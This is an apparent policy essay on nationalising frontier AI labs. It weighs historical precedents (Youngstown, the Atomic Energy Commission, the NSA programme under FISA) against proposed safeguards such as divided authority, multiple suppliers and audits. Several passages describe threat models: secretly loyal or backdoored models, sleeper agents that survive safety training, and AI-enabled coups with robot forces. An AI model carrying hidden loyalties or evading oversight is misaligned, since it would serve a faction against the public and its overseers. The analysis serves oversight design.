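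Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power in 1947 and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman gave back the mills at once, although a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle to seizing OpenAI by executive order. It would also complicate Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs under the Defense Production Act. In 1952 that Act still allowed the government to take some property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome. Congress let those powers lapse the following year.

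The Court took 55 days from the seizure to its ruling in *Youngstown*, which is fast for such a case but slow if AI capabilities change every week. Congress did not act in that time, although Truman invited it to. The companies could sue because they still had their own managers, lawyers and money, as Anthropic did when it challenged its blacklisting in 2026. If the state owned a lab outright, nobody inside it would be in the same position to sue. If Congress authorised the takeover, *Youngstown* would support the President.

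A president may also gain control without a formal seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects government control to grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It describes how officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and labs handled the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model by working out their response as they went along, with no settled rule about who could decide. An informal understanding that labs will consult the White House before a release is much harder to challenge in court than an executive order, which a judge can strike down.

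Rozenshtein counts *Youngstown* among the exceptions to a long pattern of judicial deference. In 1944, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Truman's seizure was about an industrial dispute at home, on which Congress had already expressed a view. A president who described a state AI project as a defence against foreign attack would have a better chance in court.

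### Civilian control of nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress set up after the scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946, is the closest American precedent for a state AI project with strong public checks. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that produced it. Five civilians ran the commission. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

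A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the commission. Few congressional committees have had as much influence over a secret programme. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so its members could ask questions before any scandal arose. The committee also developed an expert staff and could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do.

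The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy often used its influence to make the programme bigger. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, the committee's chair, pressed Truman to go ahead, which he did in January 1950. A well-informed committee can prevent a president from acting in secret and still encourage him to take more risks.

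The commission was also meant to keep the bombs out of military hands. Truman refused the armed forces' request for custody in 1948. But the Act let the President order the commission to hand over weapons, so civilian custody could end without a vote in Congress. In April 1951, with the Korean War going badly, Truman gave the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. Eisenhower transferred many more. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer hold it separately, and by 1967 the Defense Department had custody of all finished weapons.

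A civilian AI agency could lose control to the military much faster, because the military would need only a copy of a model's weights. The agency would still have the original, so outsiders might not notice any change.

Civilian control did not stop the commission from hiding information that would embarrass it. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official told staff not to release any document that mentioned human experiments and might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The Albuquerque Tribune identified several of the patients in 1993, long after Congress had abolished the commission and the Joint Committee.

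### Abuses that Congress and the courts missed

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters, and that the FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups. The FBI had also sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. For decades the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of telegrams from three private companies.

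These abuses continued under presidents of both parties, while Congress paid for the agencies and could have questioned them at any time. The first evidence came from outside government. In 1971 activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed its files to newspapers, and in December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The Church Committee then used powers that journalists lack to obtain classified files and question officials. Its work led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve national security surveillance.

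That court later approved one of the largest domestic surveillance programmes in American history. From 2001 the NSA had collected Americans' telephone records in bulk on the President's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court that a law letting investigators demand records "relevant" to an investigation covered the records of nearly every call. The judges heard only the government's side, and more than a dozen of them renewed the programme over the next seven years.

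The court did act on one serious violation. In 2009 the Justice Department reported that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of telephone numbers, most of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton restricted access to the records for several months. He enforced the programme's rules but let the collection continue, and the public knew nothing about it.

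Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law. Secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so publicly.

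Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013 made it possible to challenge the US government's bulk collection of phone records in court. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. Snowden's documents included an order covering a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union. The ACLU sued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection. The following month, Congress passed a statute ending the programme.

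The 2015 law came nine years after the secret approval, and the public did not have the evidence for the first seven of those years. The law also let outside lawyers argue before the secret court and required the government to publish versions of the court's major rulings. These reforms have had some effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes limits the court imposed on disclosing Americans' identities after an outside lawyer raised the risk.

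### The watchdogs since 2025

Congress created inspectors general after the Watergate scandal to put independent auditors inside the departments (The Washington Times, 2025). In 2020 Trump dismissed two of them, including the one involved in the Ukraine case. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to explain such dismissals. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 more without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice or detailed reasons.

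Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, led by Robert Storch, who had held the post at the Pentagon and would have been a natural choice to investigate a military AI project. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive (2025), but she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider 30 days out of work an irreparable harm. Trump could have given notice and dismissed them a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

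The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, lost members in the same month. In 2014 it had concluded that the bulk telephone programme lacked a sound legal basis, and it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In January 2025 the White House removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the White House wanted to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs".

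Judge Walton, who had restricted the telephone programme in 2009, heard their case and ruled in their favour in May 2025. He wrote that unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

The appeals court suspended his ruling on 1 July. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) reasons that the law creating the board contains no wording that restricts removal. Courts have sometimes inferred such a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises. At a hearing in November 2026, the members' lawyer replied that Congress had shown it meant to restrict removal when it moved the board out of the President's executive office and deleted a crucial clause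 from the law, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

Both kinds of watchdog still exist. An April 2026 report on foreign intelligence surveillance by the board's staff found that FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But the Justice Department's inspector general said in October 2025 that he could not conclude the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

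A secret ruling suggests that the drop in searches may partly reflect how the FBI counted them. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. By 27 October it had published neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to demand the ruling's release. Clayton, who is responsible for releasing it, also coordinates the government's AI policy as chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

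The same dispute shows that Congress can still use an expiring law as leverage. The power to collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the surveillance act lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democrats had refused to extend it after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official without intelligence experience, as acting intelligence director. A senior Democrat told Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, that the parties had been "on the cusp" of a deal before Trump chose Pulte. But collection continued, because the court's March order had already authorised it for another year. An expiry date in a law on state AI would put little pressure on a president if an existing authorisation remained in force after that date.

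### The power to dismiss officials

In *Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning follows unitary executive theory, under which officials who use executive power must answer to the President, as he answers to the voters, and do so only if he can dismiss them.

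Supporters of this view can say it strengthens democratic control of AI. An unelected expert commissioner whom nobody could remove might do as much damage as a bad chief executive, and voters would have no remedy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. She warned of a President with "far greater power than ever before", as FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes her.

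The majority's argument is strongest for officials who make rules and prosecute companies. It is weaker for officials who tell Congress what the executive has done, because a president who can dismiss them can also reduce what voters know when they judge him. The Court's rule may not cover agencies that exercise no executive power. On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a special case because of its history.

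A state AI project would be much more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve. Congress probably could not give the members of a new Atomic Energy Commission the protection from removal that the original members had in 1946. The limits Sanders's bill puts on removing commissioners may also be invalid, because the Court rejected the same limits for the FTC. Without them, the President could direct the fund's votes.

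Congress could require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before such a commission could act. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts have never questioned general procedural rules, but that these might slow agencies or stop them from acting. Taking powers back from an agency could be harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch expects presidents to veto laws that do so, and Congress might need a two-thirds majority to override them.

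The administration wants to extend its argument to ordinary staff. In March 2026, in a case involving two immigration judges, the board that hears civil servants' appeals accepted that no one, including Congress, may restrict the President's power to remove certain officials. The judges' lawyer told CBS News that this reasoning could let a president dismiss every civil servant at will (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). The full Federal Circuit agreed to hear the judges' appeal.

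Other courts have ruled against the administration's claim. Chuzi (2026), who represents dismissed employees, cites two recent rulings in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*. An appeals court in Virginia also held that the CIA must follow its own procedures before dismissing a group of officers, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The officers won a right to seek reassignment and appeal, but not a right to keep their jobs. Engineers at a state AI project might get only the same limited rights.

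### Whether public checks can replace private ones

Congress and the courts have powers that no newspaper or rival lab has. But in the surveillance cases, they did not fully use those powers until someone outside the government's control supplied evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that Congress and the courts would stop 80 percent of the misuses they learned about, while private actors alone would stop 20 percent. If half of all misuses came to light, Congress and the courts would stop 40 percent of the total, and private actors alone would stop 10 percent. If a takeover cut the share that came to light to one in ten, Congress and the courts would stop only 8 percent, which is less than private actors alone would stop when half came to light.

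Public bodies have their own sources of information about a state project. The Joint Committee had a legal right to information, inspectors general can read classified files, and the Justice Department reported the NSA's violation in 2009. These sources work best when officials break a programme's rules. They have been much less effective when the programme itself was the abuse, because the people receiving the reports had already approved it or could not discuss it.

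Private ownership does not guarantee better information. Three telegraph companies helped the NSA and its predecessors for decades without telling their customers. Private checks also need the state. Anthropic's refusal would have achieved much less without an independent judge, and whistleblowers need legal protection. A takeover would therefore leave Congress and the courts with their legal powers but with fewer people to bring them evidence.

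Congress could also find it harder to question a project that belonged to the executive branch. A lab's chief executive cannot claim executive privilege, which presidents use to keep some internal communications from Congress. If an official defies Congress on the President's instructions, the prosecutor who would bring the contempt case works for the President. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a failed operation against gun smuggling, and his own department declined to prosecute. When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, they should find it easier to get documents from OpenAI or Anthropic than from Clayton's task force.

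## Ways to keep several checks in a state-led project

A government could take charge of frontier AI without putting all of it under one official. Congress could divide the work among several organisations, or give outsiders the right to inspect it or withhold consent. These arrangements would restore some of the checks that a takeover weakens, but someone would have the power to end each of them.

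### Safeguards inside one project

Forethought advises governments to avoid a single AI project unless they need one to reduce other dangers. If they create one anyway, it recommends a partnership with private companies over nationalization. A company under contract keeps its own board, lawyers and money, and the contract could preserve its power to refuse by letting either side veto especially dangerous projects. But the government could leave the veto out of the next contract, and a company with no other large customer would struggle to object.

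Congressional committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows how much a committee can learn if the law entitles it to information. Forethought would include legislators from every major party among the overseers, and would also have the AI alert independent outsiders if anyone asked it to help with a coup. These alerts might replace some of the whistleblowers a lab loses when AI takes over its research. A president could not abolish a congressional committee, but he could keep information from it. Whoever controlled training could also train the next model not to send the alerts.

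Formal rules would require the AI to obey the law and forbid officials to use it for the gain of a person or party. They would do some of the work of employees who refuse improper orders. Somebody has to decide what the rules mean in a disputed case, however, and Forethought sees a danger in each obvious answer:

- If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain too much power, because they may have intended something no other reader could see.
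- If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to seize power.
- If it relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw.

Forethought most firmly recommends testing the rules and the models on a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on them. The project's leaders could still rewrite any rule that Congress had not put into law.

Dividing authority inside the project would force a plotter to persuade or deceive several people. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review all the code. The project could also compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights immediately after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If someone later altered the weights, they would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty inserted during training. The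 director could also undo the division of authority by reorganising the teams or putting allies in charge of them.

The last safeguard is to share the AI's capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access. How widely Forethought would share them depends on the danger:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use |
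| Hacking | At first only those securing critical systems, under close monitoring; later, more people |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and public testing bodies |
| Political and general strategy | The public if possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

If an opposition party could use the same AI strategist as the President, it could work out what he might try and prepare for it. But someone with far more computing power can get more out of the same model, and the project could disable outsiders' accounts in minutes.

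### One project trains and many companies sell

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what a central project may do. It would only carry out the initial training, in which a model acquires general abilities from an enormous amount of data, and test the resulting model for safety. It would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which the companies would adapt and compete to sell. A fuller version, raised in discussion of their paper, would include more than five companies. The project could not sell services, lobby politicians or try to influence public opinion.

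The companies would still compete for customers, so more people would have access to strong AI. They would also employ independent experts who could notice faults in the models. There would be no race to neglect safety during initial training, because no other Western project could legally train a bigger model.

But every company would start from the same model, and if the project's director had built a secret loyalty into it, all their products might inherit that loyalty. In 2024, researchers trained sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour, and found that later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The companies would need the project's data and code to audit for a secret loyalty.

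The project would also need to do some later training itself, to produce AI researchers that could help build the next model, so it would have a very capable AI workforce before any company did. The plan's division between creating a model and adapting it has also become less clear since 2024, because labs now spend much more on later training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. If adapting a model becomes nearly as expensive as creating it, few companies will be able to afford to do it.

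The project's director, or a president who cited national security, could stop the arrangement by withholding the next model. The companies could sue if Congress had given them a right to the model, but they could not train a replacement while they waited for a ruling.

### Several suppliers for the armed forces

Buying the AI for autonomous weapons from several independent labs, as Forethought recommends, would keep rival labs as a check on one another.

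Suppose three labs each supply a third of an army's robots, and the head of one lab has made his robots secretly loyal to him. He then controls a third of the force, which could be far more than the few battalions that have sometimes been enough for a coup. The government is safe only if the other two-thirds can fight back, so those robots must not depend on a network that his could disable.

Someone who lawfully commands all the weapons could stage a coup even if there are several suppliers. Forethought therefore also suggests two ways to divide command. One is to give each junior officer control of a small group of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by persuading the officers to obey. The other is to require several people to approve any order for a large force to act together, and perhaps to let a court veto it.

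Either method would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. American nuclear forces require at least two officers to act together to launch a land-based missile. That rule prevents a rogue officer from starting a war, but the President alone can order a launch. A similar rule for robots could prevent a president's coup only if it applied at the top of the chain of command, which might slow the response to a real attack.

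Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and some might refuse an unlawful order. It also suggests an emergency off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgment. Who holds the switch would matter a great deal, because a president who held it could turn off the robots defending Congress instead of having to defeat them.

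The Pentagon could end this arrangement by buying everything from the best or cheapest supplier. A president might also claim that Congress cannot restrict how the commander in chief gives orders. A country could not combine the arrangement with a complete merger of its labs. Even the training-only plan would undermine it, since six companies that had adapted the same model would not be independent suppliers.

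### Why the United States has two weapons laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore show that rivalry can continue when the state owns both competitors. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly towards a hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, objected that it would draw people and resources away from Los Alamos. Teller won the support of the Air Force and of Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chair, and the commission gave way. The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952.

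Los Alamos still tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two devices failed badly in 1953, but the lab went on to design the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Its founders created it to get faster progress and new ideas, not to restrain anyone's use of the bomb.

The rivalry did produce expert criticism. During the Cold War the two laboratories competed formally to design warheads, and nuclear tests were the final proof of whether a design worked. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that after the United States stopped testing in 1992, it had to rely much more on experts, both within each laboratory and at the other one, to find problems.

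Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two US laboratories that design nuclear warheads, each examine the other's warheads with their own computer models and experiments. Each director also reports every year on the condition of the weapons. Federal law requires the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to pass these reports to the President unchanged, and the President must send them to Congress. Officials may not stop a director from giving Congress a professional opinion. Congress could give the heads of rival state AI labs the same protection.

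AI auditors cannot stage the real political crisis in which an AI would act on a secret loyalty, just as weapons designers at Los Alamos cannot explode a warhead to check it. A second laboratory with its own methods and models might notice something the first missed.

Review alone may not maintain experts' skills. The US nuclear weapons laboratories had not held a full-scale design competition since 1992, according to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015), so their designers had not been able to use all their skills. The National Academies wanted the laboratories to compete again by designing new warheads and assembling prototypes. State AI labs might need similar contests because they would not compete for customers.

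Neither laboratory is independent of the executive. Private contractors run them, but both work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. Livermore can warn that a Los Alamos warhead might fail, but its review does not cover whether a president should use the weapon. The government can also silence an expert it employs. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after hearings that considered, among other issues, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified against him.

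The executive can also propose ending the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, though Congress controls the money. In 1995 an advisory panel recommended that Livermore give up most of its nuclear weapons work. President Clinton kept both laboratories, partly because the country would need independent reviews of its weapons if it permanently stopped testing them.

### A foreign partner's consent

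Allies could have a say in how a state uses its AI. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943. Britain had done important early research on the atomic bomb and wanted to rejoin the American effort. The two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the cooperation.

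The United States needed Britain's consent under the Quebec Agreement only once during the war. On 4 July 1945 a British representative on the Combined Policy Committee agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, and Churchill later wrote that the decision had never been an issue. The agreement meant that Britain knew of the plan and could object, but Britain also wanted the bomb to be used.

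The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know that Britain could veto an American attack. When leading senators found out in 1947, they demanded an end to the veto. Britain was seeking American economic aid and had become the more dependent partner, so it could not keep the veto. It gave up the right in January 1948, after less than five years.

An AI agreement would also have to go further than the Quebec Agreement, which covered attacks on other countries. To prevent a coup, a partner country would need a say in how the government used AI at home, and few governments would accept that. Each partner also adds a risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

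Forethought suggests that countries could share influence in practice if several of them developed frontier AI or controlled essential parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. Their governments could restrict supplies to a leader who misused AI, and no American official could overrule them. The restrictions would take effect slowly, though, because chips already in a data centre would keep running.

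### Private labs under public supervision

The remaining option keeps the labs private and gives outsiders more power to inspect them. This would preserve rival employers, investors and a supplier's right to refuse, and auditors would give outsiders knowledge they now lack. The United States took a small step in this direction with September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed.

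The one-page accord has four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to assess the controls, and an independent board committee is to receive reports from the team and the auditor. CNA reported that the companies also agreed, at their 3 December meeting with the government, to announce by the end of the year how they would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

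These promises would not give the public an auditor of its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the rules for auditors, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who will audit them. A lab that can choose its auditor and decide what the auditor sees can avoid the hardest questions.

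The accord also singles out dangers such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access they should not have. An auditor could confirm that a lab handled them all well without asking whether its chief executive or an official was using the models to gain power.

Any company could abandon the accord without legal penalty. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to host evaluators are also voluntary.

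No binding federal rule had followed by early December. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI has endorsed the idea of mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

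Even a Democratic Congress may not be able to pass such a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will have, and the administration has opposed binding safety requirements, as Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) explains. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January, they can back their requests with subpoenas.

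Some states have gone further. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors. A president cannot repeal a state law, though Congress could override it. According to Legal 500, an override has become much less likely since the election.

### Which safeguards a leader could remove

Hadshar and Davidson object that a single project could drop any check that is only a matter of policy, and their objection applies to most of these designs. They have seen no plan that adequately explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. Competition is harder to escape because customers can go elsewhere. If OpenAI stopped selling its best models, its customers would go to Anthropic or Google, but a single project's customers would have no alternative.

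The strength of the objection depends on what a leader would lose by removing a safeguard and who would notice. Nobody has tried these designs with frontier AI, so the comparison below is a judgment based on how they would work.

| Safeguard | What a leader would lose by removing it | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and divided authority inside one project | Little, once AI does most of the work | The project's staff |
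| Companies' access to the project's models | Sales and political support from the companies | The companies, immediately |
| Several military suppliers | Bargaining power over the remaining supplier | The suppliers that lost their contracts |
| Rival state labs | Expert criticism, which the leader may not want | Staff and legislators from the labs' home states |
| A foreign partner's consent | Whatever the partner supplies | The partner, if it can see how the AI is used |
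| Supervision of private labs | Public trust, and perhaps a lawsuit if the law requires it | Auditors, if they are free to speak |

Competition is also less secure than the objection suggests, because a government can end it by policy too. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of most American railways, under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran competing lines as a single system. A future Congress could give a president similar power over AI labs, and using it would end the competition between them.

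Even without a takeover, rivalry between firms depends on competition law. The Federal Trade Commission helps enforce that law, and since *Slaughter* the President can dismiss its members at will. States and private parties can also sue, and some have already brought cases over the labs' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings the accord requires may raise similar concerns.

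Competition also protects only what customers can see and care about. It gives a lab a strong reason to keep selling good models, but hardly any to keep a rule against helping with coups if customers would never learn the rule was gone. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons while it had plenty of rivals. Private labs' rules of use are therefore also a matter of policy, and a lab can change them on its own unless a law or contract prevents it.

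The objection still has force, because it is hard to end competition in secret. A president who merged the labs would have to act against several rich companies that could go to court and the press. But the director of a single project might remove a safeguard by privately instructing an AI system.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It thinks they are still worth having, partly because some can't be removed without another party's agreement, and partly because leaders might not consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. Today's leaders have a selfish reason to agree to such limits, since none can be sure who will control the strongest AI later. That reason is strongest before the state takes over AI development, while nobody knows who would run the project.

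Wilson's takeover of the railways ended in March 1920, when Congress returned them to their owners, and the companies, tracks and trains still existed. AI labs would be harder to separate after a merger had combined their staff, computers and models, and by then the project's leader might have the means to resist.
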